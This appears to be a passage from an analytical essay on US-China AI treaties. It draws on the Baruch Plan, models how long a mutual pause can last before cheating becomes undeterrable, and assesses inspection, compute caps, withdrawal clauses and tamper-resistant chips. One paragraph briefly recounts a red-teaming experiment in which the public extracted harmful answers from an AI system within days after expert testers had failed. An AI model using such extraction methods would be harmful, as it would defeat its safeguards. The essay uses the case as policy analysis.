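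The Soviet Union would therefore have had to reveal its uranium deposits and accept foreign control of its atomic industry while the United States still had bombs. Washington could have kept those bombs if it later decided that the system wasn't good enough. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would settle the details of enforcement later. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have had to disarm first and trust that Stalin was not building his own.

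Each government wanted the other to take the risky step first. Moscow also objected to letting foreign inspectors into a closed country, and without the veto it could expect to lose votes in a United Nations where most members sided with Washington. American actions did not help. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, in the middle of the negotiations, and in August Truman signed a law that restricted the sharing of atomic information even with Britain.

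On 30 December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The talks continued into 1948 without an agreement.

Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever terms Washington offered. He had ordered a crash programme to build one in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch's speech, and his spies had already supplied details of the American design. The case shows a follower refusing an agreement and trying to catch up in secret, as the argument predicts, but it can't show that the order of the stages caused the refusal.

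The American offer is harder for pessimists to explain, because they would expect a state with no effective rival to have no interest in limits. But many of the scientists who advised Washington expected the monopoly to last only a few years. Trading a temporary advantage for a permanent ban on everyone else's bombs was a good bargain for the United States as long as it disarmed last, and Truman was never willing to disarm first.

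Some people wanted to use the US nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was usually close to pacifism but proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In much of his writing at the time, however, Russell argued for threatening war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy, which would have meant imposing something like the Baruch Plan by force.

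Washington never tried, partly because its advantage was smaller than it looked. The United States had about 9 atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948, and few of its bombers could carry them. It had sent most of its wartime army home, while the Soviet army was still large enough to overrun much of Western Europe. In May 1949 an American military study concluded that a planned attack with 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities could kill as many as 2.7 million people, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its armies from advancing.

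Truman also had political and moral reasons to refrain. An unprovoked nuclear attack would have appalled many Americans and probably broken up the Western alliance. When the Soviets blockaded Berlin in 1948, he supplied the city by airlift. He also sent bombers to Britain of the type that had attacked Hiroshima, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin avoided shooting down the transport planes, but he kept up the blockade for almost a year despite the American nuclear monopoly.

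American intelligence also overestimated how long the lead would last. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, ending a monopoly that Washington had expected to keep for several more years.

By the definition used here, the American atomic monopoly was never a decisive lead, because the Soviet army could respond in Europe and Soviet scientists caught up in four years. The monopoly is therefore a good test of how states behave when one is far ahead, but a weak test of what a leader would do if nobody could stop it. Having an atomic bomb did not help American scientists invent the next weapon any faster, but a lead in AI might speed up the leader's further progress if the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues measure becomes strong enough. The follower could then be further behind after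 four years than it was at the start.

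## How long an AI pause leaves time to answer cheating

If two states pause AI development together, neither gains on the other unless one cheats. A state that discovers cheating has to respond before it falls behind for good, and the time it has to do so may shrink as the pause goes on. This is a problem for long pauses such as the one proposed in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026.

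In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how long such an agreement could last. In the model, a leader and a follower stop improving their AI but continue safety research and keep adding chips. The model derives the response time, which the earlier inequality for staying in a treaty took as given.

### How the follower catches up

A follower progresses through its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. In the simplest version of the model,

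follower's speed = a + δG,

where a is the speed of its own research, G is its distance behind the leader, and δ is the share of that distance that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the follower is 30 points behind on some index of capability. Its own research adds 1 point a month, and diffusion closes 13 percent of the remaining gap each month. The follower gains 4.9 points a month at first, but diffusion slows as there is less left to copy. After six months, it is still about 10 points behind and gaining only 2.2 points a month. Catching up takes about 12 months, compared with about six at the initial speed.

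Gan fits the full model to a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, though the first is close to current estimates of China's lag. The fitted model implies that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start, but nobody has measured that share.

### Why the response window shrinks

The model assumes that computing power, or compute, doubles every six months, even during the pause. Research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. After 24 months the follower has 16 times as much compute and could do its own research four times as fast. In the example above, that would cut the catch-up time from about 12 months to 5.2. In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up while the follower catches up, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74.

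The gap between the leading country's best model and the follower's is the same as when the pause began. But the pause still lets both countries expand their capacity to build better models, like a naval treaty that freezes fleets but lets every party build shipyards.

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme:

w = T − ℓ.

The baseline sets ℓ, the delay in responding to cheating, to zero. This makes the agreement look more robust than it would be, because a leader would first have to convince its own officials that the other side had cheated, and then reassemble its research teams.

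### What monitoring must achieve

Both governments also have to want the agreement. Gan gives each country the same four payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other side does not respond (B) | 3.2 |
| Both pause (C) | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other side advances (S) | 0.6 |

These numbers come from assumed values and risks. Survival is worth 1 and full control of the outcome is worth another 4. Two countries that both pause or both race share control equally, so each gets 1 + 2 = 3 if there is no catastrophe. A mutual pause carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a separate loss of 0.2, so C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A race carries a 40 percent risk and a loss of 0.8, so R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

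Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Let m be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret programme, in findings per month. At a rate of 0.05, inspectors would need 20 months on average. The chance that they find the programme within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other side restarts and the cheater gets only the payoff from a race. A country therefore complies if

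C ≥ e^(−mw) × B + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

Rearranging gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(B − R)/(C − R)].

Here ξ measures the temptation to cheat and equals ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from avoiding a race. If a unit of monitoring costs η, then

m ≤ (C − R)/η.

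With η set at 27, neither country will accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. The agreement can hold only while the monitoring it needs stays within that limit, which requires a window of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89, months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Payoff after paying for it | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
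| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 18.9 | 6.89 | 0.0556 | 1.00 | Just |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than pay for them.

Monitoring can be enough to deter cheating without being likely to stop it. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters a breakout would catch only 32 percent of breakouts in time. In theory that is enough, because a cheater gets 1.0 if caught in time and 3.2 if not, for an expected payoff of 2.5 (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2), the same as from complying. But if a government cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three. Reducing that to one in ten would take 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times what either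 country would pay for. A legislature seems very unlikely to approve a treaty with those odds.

Even when the agreement is possible, it isn't certain. If each side expects the other to race, racing remains the best choice for both.

### What changes the date

The table below shows how the last month in which cooperation is possible shifts when one input changes. All results are for a planned pause of 36 months.

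| Change from the baseline | Last month cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and gains nothing from diffusion | Cannot start |

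Cheaper monitoring helps most. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed.

Cooperating becomes more valuable when the follower does as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32 percent. With an assumed risk of 10 percent, that reduction raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

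If the follower had as much compute as the leader but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. Halving the cost of monitoring would let an agreement start, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last only about five months.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the monitoring cost and the risks in the payoffs are also illustrative. The baseline keeps the leader's opportunity to cheat constant by always giving the follower 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation can fail at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

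The model also treats being overtaken as defeat, which its own simulation doesn't support. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the follower passes the leader's frozen level. But the leader has far better research when it restarts, and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. Breaking out benefits the follower only if it can do something decisive during its temporary lead, such as disabling the leader's weapons.

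The payoffs are also milder than those in the scenario behind the model, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At that level of risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart would not be believable and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. The finding that a growing stock of chips shortens the response window is therefore much more secure than any particular date.

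### Plan A's five-year pause

*AI 2040* presents its proposal, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the pause may continue indefinitely if researchers still don't know how to make more advanced AI safe.

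Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, describes a plan for the two governments to jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could audit. The plan estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

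That estimate is plausible under the square-root rule. With 1.5 percent of the compute, a project would have about 12 percent of the research speed, so a year of normal progress would take it about eight years. Published algorithms would speed it up, though, and *AI 2040* requires companies to publish theirs. A commenter in *Additional research for Plan A* notes that algorithms spread to secret projects but compute doesn't, which is one reason the plan relies on controlling chips.

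A government could also cheat with its declared chips, by deceiving the auditors or throwing them out. This is closer to the breakout in the model, where the cheater runs its full programme. A 60-month pause far exceeds the baseline limit of 18.9 months, but the baseline differs from Plan A in two important ways.

Compute would grow more slowly under Plan A. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, quotes the plan's own figures for 2034 to 2040, which amount to growth of between 26 and 100 percent a year. Doubling every six months is growth of 300 percent a year. But it works against the plan that, with public algorithms and a shared ceiling on capability, China would probably be close to level with the United States when the pause began. Either side could then move ahead as soon as it cheated, so the time left to respond depends on how large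 a lead the cheater needs before the other side can no longer recover.

The first row below comes from Gan. The other rows are rough calculations using Plan A's growth rates in the same equations, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly growth in compute | Limit with a follower six months behind | Limit between equals, if a lead worth 12 months of full-speed research is decisive |
|---|---|---|
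| 300% | Month 18.9 | Month 12.4 |
| 100% | About month 35 | About month 22 |
| 58% | About month 50 | About month 31 |
| 26% | The whole pause | About month 60 |

An agreement between equals would last all five years only at the slowest growth rate, and even that result assumes a decisive lead takes 12 months to build. Plan A would pause AI at a much more advanced stage than the baseline does, when AI could speed up research far more. If a lead of less than 6.89 months were decisive, an agreement between equals could not start at the baseline monitoring cost.

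Forethought fears that gaining the lead might take only days. Most of the growth in compute would come before the pause, with a roughly hundredfold increase by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's estimate, each tenfold increase makes AI-driven research about five times as fast. By 2040, progress that would otherwise have taken a year might take less than a day, or nearly four days under the square-root rule.

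A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some work takes time however many chips a project has. If researchers must wait a week for the result of an experiment, more chips won't shorten that week. This is a good reason to doubt the whole process could finish in a day, but a weaker one to doubt it could finish in a month or two.

Plan A proposes that each side be able to quickly destroy the other's computing power. American data centres would sit in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side. Forethought doubts that governments would use this ability. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed its data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return, whereas both countries would keep theirs if China did nothing. A president or party leader might hesitate for several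 days, which could be too long. The Allies had far more time to respond to German rearmament and still failed to act.

Forethought nevertheless supports the basic idea of a negotiated slowdown. It leans toward freezing chip production first and letting software improve slowly. The model lends this some support, because the response window stops shrinking if compute stops growing. But the modeled pause also freezes software, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain if software kept improving.

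### What inspectors learn

Besides requiring money and staff, monitoring can reveal information that helps an enemy attack, as Coe and Vaynman point out. Two states that both want limits may therefore find no level of inspection that is both enough to deter cheating and safe to accept.

Gan leaves out the damage done when monitoring exposes secrets. If that damage grew with the amount of monitoring and came to more than about three-quarters of the money spent on monitoring, the baseline agreement could not start.

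*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to AI. The problem is worst where forbidden and permitted work happen in the same building. A missile silo is large, fixed and useful for little else, so inspectors can learn what they need without seeing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI data centre falls in between, because its size and power supply make it easy to spot, but the same chips may serve customers, spies and the armed forces.

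An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might ask how many chips the data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

Daley accepts that better AI would help inspectors detect cheating from less information, but argues that the same tools would also extract more secrets from whatever they collect. A series of harmless-looking usage reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and records of power use, the reports might show when its next model was due. An inspected state would also have to worry about what future AI could learn from data the other side had stored.

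The state might therefore share less, which makes the other side doubt its compliance more and demand more access. Daley says a technically better monitoring system can make agreement harder in this way. In the model's terms, better AI lowers the cost of monitoring but raises the security risk, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

States may be able to show that they are complying without revealing other information. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme combines special monitoring hardware with a jointly verified data centre that could run checks without exposing the underlying information. Daley also wants systems that reveal only evidence of compliance, but considers it unproven that they would work against a hostile government.

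Deciding how much doubt about compliance to accept is a political judgment that engineers can't make. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither government's number came from them. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Opponents of an AI pause could likewise treat every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify the pause.

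### What a limit on compute measures

Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge what a model will be able to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes thresholds for the computation used in training. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so it can leave evidence before the model is finished. Early evidence matters because inspectors who discover a forbidden model after its makers have copied it are too late.

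The same amount of computation doesn't always produce the same capability. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 100 units of computation, and each year better algorithms triple what developers can do with each unit. Two years later, a legal run could produce a model that would have needed 900 units when the parties signed.

Developers could also split a run among several companies or countries and keep each part below the limit. Even without a new training run, they can improve a model's answers by letting it use more computation on each question. Daley therefore thinks it is reasonable to monitor training compute for now, but not permanently. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new methods of development could weaken their agreement. Astral Codex Ten describes an extreme case in which a university's computers would be enough to train a dangerous model, and no government could be confident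 that its rival wasn't hiding a few such computers.

Better algorithms would also shorten the response window faster than the growth in chips suggests, because a cheater would start its secret programme with them. Plan A would make these algorithms easy to obtain by requiring companies to publish new ones. An international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use, but Forethought points out that a cheater could start using all the banned ones at once. Inspectors who only counted chips would miss this growing advantage.

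## Treaty terms meant to survive a change in the AI lead

As of early December 2026, the United States and China were talking about AI but had not agreed to limit its development. Proposed treaties would limit it, mostly through terms that resemble those in older treaties. A country leading in AI could get around many of these terms by preparing before it withdraws.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

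Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. The two governments had last held one in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). At their Washington summit in September, they named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said its purpose was "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

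Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents the planned channel would cover or what each side would report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. The channel would not slow either side's research, but it could keep an accident from looking like an attack, which would be valuable if each side also feared sabotage.

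Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

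China's foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in 2024 that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

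Even a precise rule on military decisions would let both countries build more capable AI as fast as they liked. Bessent made this point when he insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

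Trump's own position is unclear. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but VOA quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

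News since Shenzhen has not changed this. On 3 December, White House officials met with six American companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord, and the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord puts no limit on either government. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to win a pact on AI safety at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, but he would need American and Chinese approval, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico.

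### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks AI developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe. They want to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which they say could take decades.

Their draft would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Some existing models already exceeded that limit in training. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow.

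The member states would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is optimistic, they would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but need two years to reach the prohibited level. A cheater would therefore have to link many small groups of chips or find much better algorithms. The draft also restricts research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the limits harder to verify. Inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to check for such research.

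An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Parties could change the computing thresholds after the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues want changes to require approval from only a few governments so that the council can react quickly. But the two members would need each other's consent, so either could block a change that threatened its lead.

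Enforcement would start with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, the coalition would disrupt the forbidden project. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover every country, so leaving would not restore a state's freedom to build superintelligence. A state that left would presumably face the same pressure as one that had never joined. An American and Chinese coalition could make that threat credible against most countries. If the United States left, China would have to lead the response, and it might be too far behind.

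The draft would require major concessions from the leader in exchange. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and risks exposing sensitive information, but they think the danger of superintelligence justifies both. If an American government stopped believing that, it would have little reason to stay in the agreement beyond fear of the response.

### Notice periods

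*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed how eight earlier agreements let states leave. The agreements covered nuclear, naval and biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. None specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly dealt with a state that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

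New START and the Biological Weapons Convention required three months' notice, the Paris climate agreement a year and the Washington naval treaty two years. The Paris agreement also barred withdrawal for its first three years, and the ozone treaties barred it for four. The United States has used the Paris exit clause twice. No state has left the ozone treaties, though this may be because compliance became cheap. Finke gives the notice period for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty requires three.

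Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an AI agreement. He considers a state outside the agreement that has been far behind but has now bought enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a member that gave notice when construction started could be free of the limits by the time the data centre was ready. Four months is a cautious choice, because the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. It is at the 28th percentile of notice periods among the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's study.

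This reasoning protects the state that leaves, but the remaining states need enough warning to restart their own programmes before the departing state gets too far ahead.

Suppose Arland is seven months ahead of Borland when a treaty stops both from training larger models. Arland quietly gets its researchers and data centres ready, which the treaty allows, and then gives notice of withdrawal. Borland starts preparing only when it receives the notice, and it needs nine months to get ready. The table shows Arland's lead in months of research at normal speed and leaves out anything Borland could copy.

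| | Four months' notice | Twelve months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Limits end | Month 4 | Month 12 |
| Borland restarts | Month 9 | Month 12 |
| Arland's lead at that point, if it obeys the limits until they end | 7 + 5 = 12 months | 7 months |
| Arland's lead at that point, if it secretly starts on day one | 7 + 9 = 16 months | 7 + 12 = 19 months |

If a ten-month lead were decisive, Arland could win by legally leaving a treaty that required four months' notice, but not one that required twelve. But if Arland cheats during the notice period, twelve months is worse for Borland, which is ready in month 9 but has to wait three more months because the treaty still binds it. A treaty with a long notice period therefore needs inspections that continue until the last day, and a rule that immediately releases Borland from the treaty if Arland obstructs them.

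A long notice period also causes the problem that Finke wanted to avoid. If Arland is leaving because an outside state will finish its data centre in month 4, a twelve-month notice period keeps it bound by the treaty for another eight months. One period can't serve both purposes well, so a treaty could require a year's notice from a state that wants to leave, but let all the members raise the limit within weeks if an outside state approaches it. The escape clauses of the 1936 naval treaty worked somewhat like this, letting parties exceed particular limits without leaving.

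Advance notice of withdrawal helps other states only if they can act on it, and the historical evidence is mixed. Japan's two years' notice gave the other naval powers time to negotiate a looser treaty, but America's six months' notice under the ABM Treaty gave Russia no way to stop American missile defences. A treaty also cannot easily stop the leading state from preparing before it gives notice, because a growing AI industry hires researchers and builds data centres anyway.

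### Making withdrawal harder

Finke includes a right to withdraw mainly because of states outside the treaty, and would omit it if none of them had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. One reason he gives for omitting it is the relative success of the Washington naval treaty. But that treaty allowed withdrawal, and Japan withdrew. It is better evidence for barring withdrawal for a fixed number of years, since Japan could not leave before the end of 1936.

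Leaving out the withdrawal clause also wouldn't stop a government determined to leave, since it could still claim a fundamental change of circumstances under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Finke thinks the emergence of an outside state with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might meet that test, though this seems doubtful if the negotiators had foreseen such a state.

Supreme-interests clauses are weak because each government judges for itself whether its reasons for withdrawing are good enough. A treaty could require the departing state to prove its case to the other members, but a state with a decisive lead could leave without doing so. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, but admits that reputation may matter less if a state with advanced AI gains little from trading with states that lack it.

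### Revising the limits

A cap on training computation has to fall as algorithms improve to hold capability steady. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, a cap of 100 units would have to drop to 33 after one year and 11 after two. A schedule of automatic cuts could lower the cap without a new negotiation each time.

The ozone treaties are the best precedent for limits that change over time. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) committed its parties mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding restrictions two years later. Members can tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, if necessary by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone. This worked partly because industry found substitutes and no country's military position depended on the chemicals. The United States and China seem much less likely to let other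 countries outvote them on AI.

Without voting, the treaty's default rule determines what happens when the parties disagree. If the cap stays the same until both approve a cut, whichever state benefits from better algorithms can block the cut. If the cap falls automatically, that state needs the other's agreement to stop the cut. Automatic cuts are safer, but the leader probably knows most about how fast algorithms are improving and has a reason to understate the pace when the parties set the schedule. The leader could also leave the treaty before a cut it disliked.

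### Deciding when to relax them

Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by whether they track the real danger (accuracy), whether everyone can tell when they have been met (verifiability), how much freedom they leave governments, and whether they have a successful precedent. None of his options scores high on both accuracy and verifiability.

A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last year before it stockpiling chips. Counting AI accidents is also fairly easy, but a state that wanted to keep the treaty's limits could stage some. Few accidents while the limits were in force would also be weak evidence that lifting them was safe.

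Progress in safety research would be the most accurate test of when to raise a treaty's cap, but it is hard to define. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system answer ten harmful questions, and none got answers to all ten. When the developers opened a version to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that raised its cap after the first result would have acted too early.

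Scher and colleagues would require, among other things, a consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work. Governments could ask a council of experts to decide when that consensus exists. But governments may weigh the dangers differently from the experts, and some would refuse to sign a treaty that let scientists overrule them.

Finke therefore suggests settling the conditions later. The cap would take effect immediately and last five years, while a new organisation worked out what should count as adequate preparation for catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI that escapes control. Its conditions would then need the parties' approval. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

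This makes sense given how little anyone knows today, but it lets the leading country leave the agreement easily. A government that expected to win the race could object to every proposed condition, refuse the extension and let the agreement end in year five without withdrawing. New START ended in a similar way when Washington declined Putin's offer to keep its limits for another year. Keeping the cap in place during a deadlock would remove that option, though the leading country might then prefer not to sign.

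### Chips that report and chips that enforce

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, propose fitting AI chips with a second processor that can produce trustworthy claims about the chip's past and future behavior. An agreement could use this processor only to report what the chip is doing, or to block anything the parties had banned.

The difference matters most after one side leaves the treaty. Suppose Arland and Borland each have a million declared chips, and Arland leaves. If the enforcing chips stay locked, each side could use the following number of chips for a large training run the next day.

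| Arland's secret preparation | Chips that only report (Arland / Borland) | Chips that enforce the rules (Arland / Borland) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 / 1,000,000 | 0 / 0 |
| 20,000 hidden chips without the processor | 1,020,000 / 1,000,000 | 20,000 / 0 |
| A way to disable the processor on its own chips | 1,000,000 / 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 / 0 |

Chips that only report let both sides resume immediately. A leader with 16 times as many chips would keep that advantage, but Borland could respond to Arland's exit right away, so a small hidden stockpile would gain Arland very little.

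Chips that enforce the rules protect Borland better than reporting chips do if nobody has cheated, since Arland gets nothing usable by leaving. But they fail much worse if Arland has prepared in secret, because Borland's own chips then prevent it from responding. In the last row, Borland would have to break the locks or make new chips while Arland used everything it had. Reporting chips can also be cheated before an exit. If Arland could forge the reports, it could train a forbidden model while Borland kept to the limits, but Borland could restart as soon as it found out.

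Much therefore depends on how hard it would be to tamper with the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely inspecting a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If 1,000 chips were compromised, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. With 100 compromised chips, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Sampling works best against a state that wants a large secret data centre, but someone trying to steal a finished model might need to compromise only one chip, which the sample would probably miss.

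Neither country is likely to trust a processor that the other designed. Aarne and Petrie propose that each side could supply one, and the chip would shut down if their answers differed. That would stop either side from secretly unlocking its own chips through a hidden flaw in the processor it supplied. But either side could presumably still shut down the other's chips by making its own processor give the wrong answer.

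A treaty could combine the two approaches by having the chips enforce the limits through the notice period and then unlock for everyone at the same time. Borland could then respond, and Arland could not start early on its declared chips. But both governments would have to believe that their chips would unlock, and a state that doubted it would have a good reason to hide some ordinary chips.

### Shared benefits

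Sharing the benefits of AI is meant to give countries, especially those behind in AI, more reason to stay in an agreement. Scher and colleagues propose offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty included a similar bargain over civilian nuclear power, and richer members of the Montreal Protocol paid into a fund that helped poorer ones replace banned chemicals.

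These benefits bind the states that receive them more than the state that provides them. A leader that hosts the best models can cut off access the day it leaves the treaty, so the follower may not want to depend on them. The chip trade is a mild example. Washington lets China buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, but Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times. Beijing may have other reasons, but a customer that expects new restrictions has less reason to rely on American chips.

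Benefits would last better if the leader couldn't take them back. The parties could place data centres in the follower's territory, or give the follower copies of approved models instead of access over the internet. But either step would also give the follower more to work with if it decided to break out of the treaty. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

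To keep the leader in the treaty, the follower also has to offer something. Its own restraint is probably the most valuable thing it can offer, since the leader suffers too if a rival loses control of a dangerous system. A payment or trade deal would matter much less to a government that expected AI to make its economy grow far faster than everyone else's.

### States that do not sign

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without making others stop, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect American and Chinese pressure to get nearly every country to join. Controls on chips should help, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. But these controls restrain newcomers and the follower more than a leader whose allies make the chips, unless the leader also opens its chip stocks to inspection.

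The Montreal Protocol is some evidence that outside pressure can get countries to join a treaty. It banned trade in the restricted chemicals with non-members, and every country eventually joined. But staying out brought no military advantage, so the same pressure may not work on a government that thinks AI could protect it from a stronger enemy.

A leader could also use an outside state as an excuse to leave the agreement. The United States cited missile threats from third countries when it left the ABM Treaty, and no one could make it show whether a smaller change to the limits would have been enough. An AI agreement could let every member raise its chip cap by the same amount, but only after evidence that an outside state has reached a stated number of chips. The leader would still gain more from each increase if it had better algorithms, but it would have a weaker case for leaving.

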